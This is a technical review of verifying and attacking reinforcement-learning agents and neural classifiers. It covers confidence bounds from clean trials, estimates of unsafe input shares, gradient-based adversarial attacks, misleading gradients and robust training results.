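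The clean trials and the SAT answers are easy to reconcile. If an agent fails with probability p in each trial, it gets through n independent trials without failure with probability (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record is the p for which this probability is 0.05:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives the rule of three, p ≈ 3/n. The same calculation gave 299 tests for the one-sensor robot with a failure rate of 1%.

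After 100 clean trials, then, an agent may still collide in about 3% of trials. The true rates turned out to be far lower than that, but not zero. When the same five agents ran again for a comparison with a shield, they collided at rates between 0.21% and 0.62%. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, but a rate as low as 0.21% requires several hundred. If these are rates per trial, a clean record over 100 trials was the likely result for every one of the agents:

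| Seed | Collision rate | Chance of 100 clean trials | Clean trials needed to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 0.21% | 81% | about 1,430 |
| 239 | 0.27% | 76% | about 1,110 |
| 12 | 0.33% | 72% | about 910 |
| 251 | 0.41% | 66% | about 730 |
| 258 | 0.62% | 54% | about 480 |

The last column is optimistic, because an agent whose collision rate equals the rate in its row has only a 5% chance of completing that many trials without a collision. The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use. If the real arena has different obstacles, no number of collision-free trials in the test arena gives a valid bound.

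### Does "unlikely" follow?

The rule of three can also be applied to agents instead of trials, to estimate how common safe agents could still be if all five tested agents fail the check. The approximation is poor for such a small number, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. So the five tabulated results, taken alone, are compatible with almost half of all such agents being safe.

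*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* mentions a formal analysis of "hundreds of trained models", none of which was safe on the whole input domain. If 250 independently trained agents had all failed, that would be strong evidence that at most about 1.2% of such agents are safe. But the paper gives verification results for only five. For its second task, Mapless Navigation, it used a faster sampling method instead of formal verification, and that method gives only probabilistic guarantees. The main evidence for "unlikely" is therefore the 780 Turtlebot agents, which the paper cites. Of those, 28 passed the collision checks and two passed all six checks, so "unlikely" is fair but "never" would be wrong.

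The objection by Cordeiro and colleagues that many inputs never come up in operation is more serious here. The Particle World check covers every combination of the eight inputs, including those in which obstacles touch the agent on all four sides. Any step from that position breaks the rule, so an agent that always moves will fail the check even if no map contains such a position. Many other combinations are impossible because the agent's position and its distance readings contradict each other. We can therefore infer little from a SAT answer alone about what happens in a real arena.

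For these five agents, the objection fails because they did collide when they ran for longer. A shield that enforced the safety rules reduced all five collision rates to zero, which suggests that the collisions came from the kind of mistake the verifier checks for. The objection is also weaker for the Turtlebot because its collision properties always leave the robot a way to avoid a collision. Some combinations of readings may still be rare in practice, and the study did not measure how often the robot would encounter them.

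The checks are too lenient in other respects. They consider one decision at a time, and Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy that is robust at every step can still violate safety over a long run because small errors add up. The Turtlebot's properties also cover only obstacles that one of three sensors detects at close range. An agent could pass all three checks and still hit something that lies between two laser beams.

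Finally, both studies tested small networks trained only on reward. The reward penalized collisions, but the training did not use the properties that the verifier checks. The 3.6% pass rate is for agents that were not trained to pass the check, so it is weak evidence of how often agents trained to pass it would succeed.

### Other agents and other kinds of policy

Corsi and colleagues found the same pattern on a task in which their properties cover every possible collision. In Jumping World, an agent moves between the cells of a grid and receives a slightly noisy reading of its own position. They took five snapshots from each of five training runs and tested each of the 25 agents for 500 episodes, or roughly 120,000 actions. No agent collided, but the verifier found unsafe inputs for all of them. When the agents started close to those inputs, they collided in about 1% to 2% of runs.

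They repeated the check on a robot navigation task, using networks with 17 inputs and two layers of 64 ReLUs. All nine agents, five trained with PPO and four with TD3, had unsafe inputs. These agents also collided in 1% or 2% of ordinary runs, which makes their failing the check less surprising. Including those from Jumping World, none of the 14 training runs produced a safe agent. By the same calculation as before, up to 19% of training runs could still produce one, so these results don't conflict with the Turtlebot results.

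Recurrent policies, which carry a memory from one step to the next, have similar weaknesses. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the percentage of violations for these policies in each cell of an 8 by 8 grid. The policies had performed well in training, but their violation rates varied across the grid.

The problem extends beyond neural networks to decision trees, which choose an action by comparing inputs with fixed thresholds. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) selected six trees with near-perfect scores on CartPole, a task in which a cart must keep a pole upright without leaving its track. Their verifier follows all possible starting states forward in time, so it checks whole runs instead of single decisions. It could not prove any of the six trees safe for 200 steps. The method overestimates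 the set of states the cart can reach, so a failed proof doesn't show that a tree is unsafe. But König and colleagues found actual failures in two of the trees. One failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about one chance in 8,000 of exposing it.

They also checked 21 trees that they had extracted from a trained neural network. None passed, and 20 had confirmed failures. This only loosely replicates the Turtlebot result, because most of the 21 had lower scores and some had as few as two possible end points. A tree that simple can be expected to drop the pole.

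Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved properties of three existing neural network agents that control internet traffic, video streaming and the scheduling of computing jobs. They used k-induction, in which a verifier looks for a violation in any sequence of k steps, starting from any state, not just the usual starting states. If there is none, the property holds for runs of any length. These proofs show that ordinary training sometimes produces networks with properties that hold without exception.

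König and colleagues also obtained proofs for most of their agents on a second task, MountainCarContinuous, in which a car must swing back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill. To pass, a policy had to get the car to the top within 200 steps from every permitted starting position, and none of the 12 initial policies did. They trained these policies further for up to five rounds, starting half of the practice runs at positions where the proof had failed. A new version replaced the old one only if the verifier could prove success from more starting positions. This produced a policy with a complete proof in 53 of 60 attempts.

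The control group is even more relevant to the claim of June 2024. Its agents went through the same rounds of training and selection but practised only from ordinary starting positions, and 46 of the 60 attempts still ended in a proof. The task is easy by the standards of verification, since the car always starts at rest and only its position varies. Still, all the agents had failed their first check, and most needed only a few more rounds of ordinary training to pass, provided that a verifier was used to choose which versions to keep.

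## How much of the input domain is unsafe, and where

A verifier returns SAT both for a network with a single unsafe input and for one that is unsafe almost everywhere. To tell such networks apart, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli proposed measuring the violation rate, the percentage of the checked input domain on which a network breaks its safety property (*Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, 2020). *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs* calls this the adversarial rate.

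The percentage of unsafe inputs depends on which inputs are counted in the total. The one-sensor robot wrongly moves at readings between 0.19 and 0.2. That is 1% of all readings from 0 to 1, but 5% of the readings up to 0.2, the only ones the rule covers. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* divides by the inputs that satisfy the precondition, which would give 5%. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs* refers to the whole input domain. Percentages from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

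### Splitting the domain until each box is settled

In *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli compute the unsafe share of the input domain with a program called ProVe. It uses branch and bound with interval bounds, halving a box of inputs whenever the bounds don't show that its inputs are all safe or all unsafe. ProVe continues past the first unsafe input, where a verifier could stop, and also records the boxes in which every input is unsafe.

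For the one-sensor robot, ProVe would start with the readings from 0 to 0.2 and cut that range in half. The lower half is safe, because the output there is always 0, and the upper half is undecided. After five cuts, everything up to 0.1875 is safe, everything from 0.19375 is unsafe, and the box in between is still undecided, so the unsafe share of the rule's domain is between 3.1% and 6.3%. Each further cut halves the undecided box, but no cut lands exactly on 0.19, so the process would go on forever. ProVe therefore stops at a chosen precision, such as that of the robot's laser sensor. Counting the leftover boxes as unsafe gives an upper limit on the unsafe share, and a limit of 0 proves that the whole domain is safe.

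With one input, only one box straddles the border between safe and unsafe. With five inputs, the border is a four-dimensional surface, and if each input is divided into 100 slices, about 100 million boxes may lie on it. ProVe can process boxes in parallel on a graphics card, and it checked 15 standard properties of aircraft networks in 1,163 seconds, compared with 25,527 for the verifier Neurify. However, the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

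Instead of the loose interval bounds, an exact counter uses a complete verifier to check whether each box contains an unsafe input and whether it contains a safe one. It splits the box only if it contains both. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, this took more than three hours for each of three networks with two inputs and two layers of 32 ReLUs. With five inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours.

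### Estimating the share from random branches

Since exact counting is #P-complete, the same paper introduces an estimator, Counting-ProVe. It samples some unsafe inputs and cuts the domain at their median, so that about half of them lie on each side. It then keeps one side, chosen at random with equal probability, and repeats. After s cuts, the remaining piece is small enough for an exact count, and the algorithm multiplies the number of unsafe inputs in it by 2^s.

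Each unsafe input remains after s coin tosses with probability 2^(−s), so the estimate is right on average even if the cuts are badly placed. A single estimate can still be far too high, so Counting-ProVe divides each one by 2^β and keeps the lowest of t estimates. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c, so a reduced estimate is too high with probability at most 2^(−β). The experiments used β = 0.02 and t = 350. With these values, the bound for one estimate is 98.6%, but the probability that all 350 are too high is at most 2^(−7), or 0.8%. The lowest estimate is therefore a lower limit on the unsafe share with more than 99% confidence. For an upper limit, the algorithm does the same with the safe inputs and subtracts the result from 100%.

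The method fails for small unsafe shares because of this last step. Dividing by 2^0.02 lowers the estimated safe share by about 1.4%, so even for a network with no unsafe inputs, the upper limit on the unsafe share would average at least 1.4%. A smaller β would help, but β = 0.002 would require 3,500 repetitions for the same confidence. Corsi and colleagues found that Counting-ProVe performs poorly when the unsafe share is about 1% or less, and in those cases they then ran a complete check with ProVe or Marabou.

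The intervals are also wide in practice. Of the 45 ACAS Xu aircraft networks, 34 break the rule that "clear of conflict" must never get the highest score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. For five of these networks, Counting-ProVe took about four hours each and returned intervals 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points wide, including one from 0.45% to 5.01%.

### Marking boxes safe by sampling

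*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents ε-ProVe, an algorithm that gives up certainty about each box to run faster. It runs the network on n random inputs from a box and marks the box safe if all of them are safe, or unsafe if all are unsafe. Otherwise, it splits the box.

The guarantee comes from the same calculation as the rule of three. If more than a fraction 1 − R of a box is unsafe, then n random inputs from the box all miss the unsafe part with probability below R^n. With n = 3,500 and R = 99.5%, that is about 2 in 100 million. Even summed over thousands of boxes, this probability stays below 0.1%, so with 99.9% confidence, at most 0.5% of every box marked safe is unsafe.

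For two networks with two inputs, ε-ProVe found safe regions covering 78.5% and 43.7% of the domain, compared with 79.1% and 44.5% by exact count. It took less than half a second for each network, while exact counting took more than three hours. But the boxes it marked safe could still be up to 0.5% unsafe. ε-ProVe marked the whole domain safe for one navigation network and one aircraft network, but a conventional verifier, VeriNet, was needed to establish that this was true.

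A second guarantee, about how much of the safe area the algorithm finds, is of little use for networks with many inputs. It holds only if the smallest permitted box fills more than 1 − R of the domain, here 0.5%. With 22 inputs, as in the navigation networks, such a box would span about 79% of each input's range, which is too coarse to locate the safe areas.

We don't need any of these algorithms just to estimate the unsafe share. For the aircraft network with the interval from 0.45% to 5.01%, a million uniformly random inputs gave an estimate of 0.75% in 0.6 seconds, with a standard error below 0.01 percentage points. Random sampling cannot prove that the share is zero. It also finds only scattered unsafe points, but a developer may need the whole unsafe region.

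More recent work concentrates on finding regions. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2024), in *PREMAP*, enclose the set of inputs that lead to a chosen output from the inside and the outside, using the linear relaxations of ordinary verifiers. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, instead train many small decision trees on random inputs, then take fresh samples from each box the trees propose and discard it if any sample is wrong. They call this RF-ProVe. On an aerospace control task, the methods had to cover 90% of the inputs that lead to a chosen action:

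| Method | Covered | Regions | Wrongly included | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 78.7% | 1,002 | 0% | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | 85.0% | 4,929 | 0.3% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 136 | 0.3% | 66 s |

Only RF-ProVe reached the target. It may do much worse on rare failures, which this comparison did not test. It learns from 20,000 random inputs, and if 0.09% of the input domain were unsafe, only about 18 of them would be unsafe. Exact methods are still infeasible for larger networks, according to the 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues.

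### Jumping World: 108 expected hits, and none

The Jumping World agents collided in none of their test runs, yet 0.05% to 0.09% of the checked input domain was unsafe, depending on the seed. Corsi and colleagues had tested each agent for about 120,000 actions. If the inputs had been drawn uniformly at random from that domain, an agent with an unsafe share of 0.09% would have met about 0.0009 × 120,000 = 108 unsafe inputs. The probability of meeting none would have been e^(−108), or about 1 in 10^47.

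Random sampling of the domain would have found unsafe inputs even for the agent with the smallest share of them, with a probability of more than 99% for 10,000 uniform draws. Corsi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that verification finds unsafe inputs that random sampling misses. Running the agents did miss them, because the inputs in a run are very different from uniform draws.

Part of the gap could come from how the domain is defined. The safety rule only matters when an obstacle is next to the agent, so if the share is a percentage of those situations alone, actions taken in the open should not count towards the 120,000. But a clean record has at least a 5% chance only if the expected number of hits is at most about 3. For that, the agent would have to be next to an obstacle in no more than one action in 36, which seems too rare for a small grid with randomly placed obstacles.

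The domain may also contain inputs that never occur. Each obstacle sensor gives a yes-or-no reading, but the paper gives its range as (0, 1). If the verifier allowed every value in between, some of the unsafe inputs it counted are impossible. The position readings are less of a problem because the verifier allowed them to deviate by up to half a cell, as the simulator does. But the simulator's noise is Gaussian, so readings near the edge of a cell may be rarer in a run than in uniform draws.

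Impossible inputs cannot be the whole explanation, because the agents did collide, in 1.1% to 2.1% of runs, when they started near the unsafe inputs. The rest of the explanation is that an agent's own decisions determine which inputs it sees next. A well-trained agent heads for its target along similar routes and rarely gets into unfamiliar positions. By the rule of three, 120,000 clean actions are compatible with a failure rate of at most 3/120,000, or 0.0025% per action. Unsafe inputs therefore came up at least 20 to 36 times less often in runs than in uniform draws, if we treat the actions as independent. (They are not quite, since consecutive actions resemble each other, so the true factor could be smaller.)

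*Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares the unsafe inputs in the pole-balancing task CartPole with the states recorded over 10,000 episodes, and finds that the agent rarely encountered the unsafe ones. The paper also calls the unsafe share of the input domain an upper bound on the probability of failure. This isn't true in general, because an agent that spends much of its time near its unsafe inputs can fail more often than the share suggests. A 2020 paper by the same researchers is more careful, and warns that the share does not measure the probability of a violation in normal use, because some states are more likely than others.

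### Starting a robot near its unsafe inputs

In the navigation task, unsafe inputs are far more common. For the five agents trained with PPO, they made up 0.8% to 2.8% of the domain. Corsi and colleagues also trained four agents with TD3, an algorithm that learns to predict the reward of actions, and got shares of 1.0% to 6.5%:

| Agent | Unsafe share | Collisions in ordinary runs | Collisions when started near unsafe inputs |
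|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, seed 0 | 1.4% | 2% | 23% |
| PPO, seed 1 | 1.9% | 1% | 17% |
| PPO, seed 2 | 2.8% | 2% | 21% |
| PPO, seed 3 | 2.1% | 1% | 20% |
| PPO, seed 4 | 0.8% | 1% | 19% |
| TD3, seed 0 | 6.5% | 2% | 34% |
| TD3, seed 1 | 1.0% | 1% | 12% |
| TD3, seed 2 | 2.1% | 1% | 19% |
| TD3, seed 3 | 4.5% | 1% | 26% |

Starting near the unsafe inputs made collisions roughly 10 to 26 times as frequent. The task's properties do not cover every collision, but the inputs that violate them are evidently dangerous in the simulator.

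The share is much less informative about ordinary runs. Agents with shares of 0.8% and 4.5% both collided in about 1% of them. Among the TD3 agents, those with larger shares collided more often near the unsafe inputs, but the PPO agents show no such pattern. A moderate relationship could easily go unnoticed with only nine agents and margins of error that are often nearly as large as the collision rates themselves.

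### Network size and activation function

Corsi and colleagues also varied the size of the networks and averaged the share over the four best agents of each size:

| Hidden layers | Jumping World | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 32 units | 0.09% ± 0.04 | 1.69% ± 1.35 |
| 4 layers of 128 units | 0.12% ± 0.01 | 2.14% ± 1.03 |
| 4 layers of 256 units | 0.17% ± 0.03 | 2.52% ± 1.58 |
| 6 layers of 256 units | 0.20% ± 0.03 | 4.59% ± 0.73 |

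They suggest preferring small networks for safety-critical tasks. The average unsafe share rises with each increase in network size in both tasks, and the gap between the smallest and largest networks is probably too big to be chance. In navigation, however, the averages in the first three rows differ by less than the agents within a row do. The effect is also modest, since the largest networks have 24 times as many units as the smallest but only two to three times the unsafe share. Some of the increase may come from the measurement. Interval bounds tend to be looser for larger networks, so if ProVe counts undecided boxes as unsafe, it could overstate the unsafe share of those networks.

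Changing the activation function had no consistent effect. Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, had the lowest average unsafe share in Jumping World (0.02%) and the highest in navigation (2.84%). Tanh, which squeezes values into the range from −1 to 1, had the highest in Jumping World (0.11%) and the lowest in navigation (1.05%). Each average comes from five agents. ReLU agents averaged 0.05% in this Jumping World experiment and 0.09% in the experiment on network size, so if both experiments used the same basic network, the choice of agents alone can nearly double the result.

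The size of the environment does not reliably predict the violation rate. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, policies with memory had an average violation rate of about 1% on a 4 by 4 grid, 13% on an 8 by 8 grid, and below 1% on a 16 by 16 grid.

### Unsafe regions differ between agents and move during training

Corsi and colleagues measured the share of unsafe inputs in each cell of the Jumping World grid. Obstacles are equally likely everywhere, so no cell is harder than another. Even so, agents that differed only in their random seed had unsafe inputs in different places.

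A test in the navigation task confirmed this. Corsi and colleagues took the unsafe inputs of the PPO agent with seed 0 and started the other four agents near them. Those agents collided in 1% to 3% of runs, about as often as usual, compared with 17% to 21% when each started near its own unsafe inputs. This rules out the simplest explanation for the earlier increase, that the starting positions were difficult for any robot. A list of one agent's failures is therefore a poor test for another agent, at least if the unsafe inputs of the other four agents would have given similar results.

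The unsafe regions also move while a single agent trains. Corsi and colleagues mapped one Jumping World agent after 440, 460, 480 and 500 training updates. The value on their map fell from 0.069 to 0.029 in a bottom-row cell near the left corner, and rose from 0.001 to 0.034, the highest on the final map, in a cell near the opposite corner. The total over all 64 cells halved between updates 440 and 460, but by update 500 it was back to about nine-tenths of its value at update 440. The agent performed about equally well throughout, so its test results did not show that one snapshot had half the unsafe area of another.

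*Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports similar instability and a possible reason for it. Agents were surprisingly safe early in training because they had not yet learned the task and tended to stay where they were. Late in training they became less safe overall as they learned shorter, riskier paths.

Corsi and colleagues warn that retraining an agent on one unsafe region may create another elsewhere. This is a risk if the developer checks only the repaired region. König and colleagues checked every permitted starting position again after each round of retraining, and they obtained complete proofs for most of their hill-climbing cars.

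## Experiments that attack classifiers and agents with small input changes

Nobody can map all the unsafe inputs of a network that takes in whole images, because the input space has too many regions to check. Researchers instead start from an ordinary image that the network classifies correctly and search for a small change that makes the network misclassify it. Most studies let each input value change by at most a small amount ε, so that a person would usually still give the image the same label.

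### Following the gradient

The gradient of a function shows how fast the function rises as each of its inputs increases. Training uses the gradient of the loss, a measure of the network's error, to adjust the weights. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and use the gradient with respect to the input x instead. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every input value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss L:

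x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

A linear function shows why small changes work so well on images. Suppose a network's score is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and each input can change by at most e. The score rises most when every input with a positive weight goes up by e and every input with a negative weight goes down by e. The increase is then e times the sum of the absolute weights. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. If e is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps, and every weight has size 0.1, the score rises by 8/255 × 0.1 × 3,072, or about 9.6. With the nine inputs of the Turtlebot's policy, it would rise by only about 0.03.

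Random noise of the same size has much less effect, because most of the changes cancel out. If each of the 3,072 changes has a random sign, the typical shift is 8/255 × 0.1 × √3,072, or about 0.17, 55 times smaller. This helps explain why random sampling made the classifiers tested by Casadio and colleagues look far more robust than a verifier could prove.

The comparison with the Turtlebot is somewhat unfair, since networks with more inputs usually have smaller weights. If the weights have size 1/√n, the shift is e√n, which is 1.7 for the picture and 0.09 for the robot, so small changes are still more dangerous for the picture. The Turtlebot agents' failures were also of a different kind, because the verifier searched wide ranges of sensor readings rather than small changes to one reading.

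In a deep network, the gradient at the starting point may be a poor guide further away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ))).

Here Π moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, PGD steps along the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length. Amir and colleagues attacked the Turtlebot agents with a method from the same family.

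Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial inputs for image classifiers in 2013, and Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM a year later. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, credit Huang and colleagues with the first systematic attack on reinforcement learning, in 2017, which used FGSM to sharply lower the rewards of agents that played Atari games. None of those networks had the defences that developers have since built, so these early results don't show how well a current network resists attack.

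### Adversarial training and its current results

The main defence for classifiers is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it the correct labels for the changed images. Training minimises the average of max L(x + δ, y), where L is the loss, x is the original image, y is its correct label, and the maximum is over all permitted changes δ. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with FGSM or PGD.

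Researchers report the result as robust accuracy, the percentage of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. The public leaderboard RobustBench measures it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and lets the attack change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range.

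*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 adversarially trained networks from this leaderboard, published between 2018 and 2024. Their average robust accuracy was 53.4%. The best network reached 75.28%, with 93.6% accuracy on unchanged images, so AutoAttack still made it misclassify about one in five of the images it normally gets right. That is a large improvement on having no defence. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a small network with ordinary training had only 13.35% accuracy under PGD with the same limit.

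Robustness also lowers accuracy on unchanged images. Bunzel found that the 98 networks averaged 7.6 percentage points below conventionally trained networks of the same or a similar design. The best conventional network reached 99.5% accuracy.

A score of 100% may not be a sensible target. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) extrapolated from networks of different sizes and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. In a small experiment, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly one image in ten had changed so much that its original label no longer fitted. Some of the answers counted as failures at 8/255 are therefore not mistakes, but the best network still scores about 15 points below the people in that experiment.

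Adversarial training can also fail completely without any sign of it on ordinary test images. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained against FGSM with a limit of 12/255 classified 80% of unchanged images correctly but had 0.00% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Two other ways of generating the input changes during training avoided this failure but reached only 30% and 32% robust accuracy.

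### A failed attack proves nothing

As with the Turtlebot agents, an attack can find adversarial inputs but can't prove that none exist. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the percentage of images around which the network is robust, while certified accuracy, which counts only images with a proof of robustness, is a lower limit.

Two attacks can give very different estimates of the same network's robustness. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, one network had a robust accuracy of 51.3% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack. Even a collection of attacks can miss many adversarial inputs. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduced an attack that changes only a few pixels and compared it with an established set of such attacks on 13 CIFAR-10 test set-ups. The new attack succeeded in 455 cases where the older set failed,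 and failed in 263 where the older set succeeded.

The same problem affects a finding that seems encouraging for agents trained by reward. Zou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train image classifiers. The network guessed labels, half of them at random during training, and received a reward of 1 for each correct guess. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 5.0% with ordinary training to 55.8%, while accuracy on unchanged images fell only from 90.7% to 88.5%. The attack could change an image by a Euclidean length of up to 7. This limit is very large, since it allows every value to change by about 32/255 at once.

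The rise occurred because PGD's gradients no longer pointed in a consistent direction. The cosine similarity between successive gradients (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite) was about 0.8 in the conventional network but about −0.2 in the reward-trained network, where each step therefore partly undid the one before. The reward-trained network's gradients were also about one-sixth as large.

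Other attacks found the adversarial images anyway:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, Euclidean length up to 7 | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD, up to 8/255 per value | 13.4% | 15.8% |
| Strongest gradient attack in AutoAttack | 13.6% | 13.7% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Images made to fool the conventional network | 5.8% | 8.3% |

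Another test by Zou and colleagues provides a check on the 55.8%. They ran PGD with a limit of 16/255 on the change to each of the 3,072 values, and the reward-trained network kept an accuracy of only 4.2%. A change within that limit has a Euclidean length of at most 16/255 × √3,072, or about 3.5, which is well within the limit of 7. If they used the same network in both tests, its true robust accuracy at length 7 is therefore at most 4.2%. Reinforcement learning had made adversarial inputs harder to find but had not removed them, as Zou and colleagues also conclude.

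Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of 32.4% under Square Attack, compared with 19.6% for adversarial training alone. Square Attack does not use gradients, so misleading gradients cannot explain the gap, although an attack designed for these networks might narrow the gap.

Developers can look for misleading gradients before they rely on a result. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, compares attacks that use the network's gradients with attacks that do not, and treats a large difference in their results as a warning. An attacker who knows the gradients should do at least as well as one who does not.

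It is unclear whether control agents also have gradients that mislead attacks. The classifiers were trained with a variant of Reinforce, one of the algorithms that Amir and colleagues used for the Turtlebot. If Reinforce generally made failures hard for gradient attacks to find, their gradient attack should have missed the most violations in the Reinforce agents, but it missed the fewest in those agents. However, the robot's networks were tiny and had a different task from the classifiers.

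### When an agent sees a false state

An agent's mistakes can compound, unlike a classifier's. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a wrong label has immediate consequences but doesn't affect the next image, whereas a wrong action changes the world and therefore what the agent sees next. In their example, a robot is approaching a moving obstacle when an attacker slightly shifts the position that the robot observes. The robot steers into a space that looks empty and hits the obstacle.

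The usual formal model adds an adversary ν to the reinforcement learning problem. At each step the world is in a true state s, but the policy π receives a false state ν(s), which may differ from s by at most ε in each value. The policy chooses its action from ν(s), while the reward and the next state depend on that action and the true s. The strongest adversary is the ν that makes the expected total reward as low as possible. Robust training looks for

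max over π of min over ν of E[Σ γ^t · r_t],

which is the policy with the highest reward against its own strongest adversary.

An attack on an agent's observations can succeed even if its network is safe on every input. The repaired one-sensor robot moves only when its reading exceeds 0.2, and a verifier has proved it safe on every input. If an attacker can add 0.002 to the reading, a true distance of 0.199 becomes 0.201, and the robot moves when it is too close to the wall. The proof still holds, because it covers the robot's response to each reading, and the attacker made the reading wrong. A safety property can cover such errors if it includes a margin, here by forbidding movement at any reading up to 0.202. Without a margin, a successful attack on the observations doesn't show that the network violates its property, and a proof of the property doesn't protect against the attack.

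Everett and colleagues' method computes, for each action, a guaranteed lower bound on the network's estimate of future reward over all true states within ε of the observation. It then takes the action with the highest bound. The guarantee covers only the network's estimates, so the chosen action can still be poor if those estimates are wrong.

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* that an optimal robust policy may not exist in the general model. They use a restricted version in which the adversary may make only changes that leave the best action the same. In this version, an optimal robust policy exists and is also optimal without an adversary. However, the restriction excludes some of the most dangerous cases. For example, the one-sensor robot has to switch between standing still and moving near a reading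 of 0.2, so a tiny change in the reading there can alter the correct action.

### Attackers that learn

A gradient attack on a single observation may cause one bad action from which the agent soon recovers. To do lasting damage, an attacker has to plan ahead, and reinforcement learning can train it to do so. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) describes and tests one such method, SA-RL, in which the attacker sees the true state, outputs a false one, and receives the negative of the agent's reward. When the state is large, the attacker must choose many values at every step. PA-AD simplifies the task by having the attacker choose only a harmful action. A gradient step then finds the change in the observation that pushes the agent towards that action.

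(An opponent in a game can also exploit an agent without access to its observations, by moves that the rules allow.)

Learned attackers are sensitive to their training settings. Andam and colleagues trained PA-AD attackers with 432 combinations of settings against agents from each of six training methods. The strongest 5% of settings against one method overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another. The researchers therefore tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers, whereas earlier studies typically used 30 to 200.

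For safety, an agent's lowest reward against any attacker is more informative than its average reward over all attackers. Of five agents, the one with the highest average earned almost no reward against some attackers, while another agent never failed that badly.

The lowest rewards varied widely between tasks. HalfCheetah and Hopper are simulated robots that learn to run and to hop. Radial, a method that trains the policy against computed bounds on its outputs, lost less than 1% of its reward to the strongest attacker on HalfCheetah but 75% on Hopper.

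### Robust training and its cost in reward

Li and colleagues compared ordinary training with training against the strongest adversary on four simulated robots. They then tested the agents with six attacks, including SA-RL and PA-AD. They also developed BARPO, which trains the agent against a weaker adversary. This adversary tries to change the agent's choice of action as much as possible, without considering how much reward the change will cost. The version in the table also mixes in ordinary training. Each cell gives the reward without an attack and then the reward under the worst of the six attacks:

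| Robot | Ordinary training | Strongest adversary | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Ordinary agents lost at least 93% of their reward under the worst attack. Training against the strongest adversary prevented the worst collapses, but it reduced the reward agents earned when they were not under attack by 32% to 72%.

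Li and colleagues attribute most of this loss of reward to the training process. Policies that are good but easy to attack score badly against the strongest adversary, so they form low-scoring regions between the robust policies. Training improves a policy in small steps and cannot easily cross these regions, so it may settle on a policy that is robust but poor. In a toy problem, this happened from about a third of the starting policies. The results for BARPO support this explanation. Without an attack, its agents earned nearly as much as ordinary agents, or more, and under the worst attack they did better than agents trained against the strongest adversary. Robustness therefore need not reduce reward as much as it did with the earlier method.

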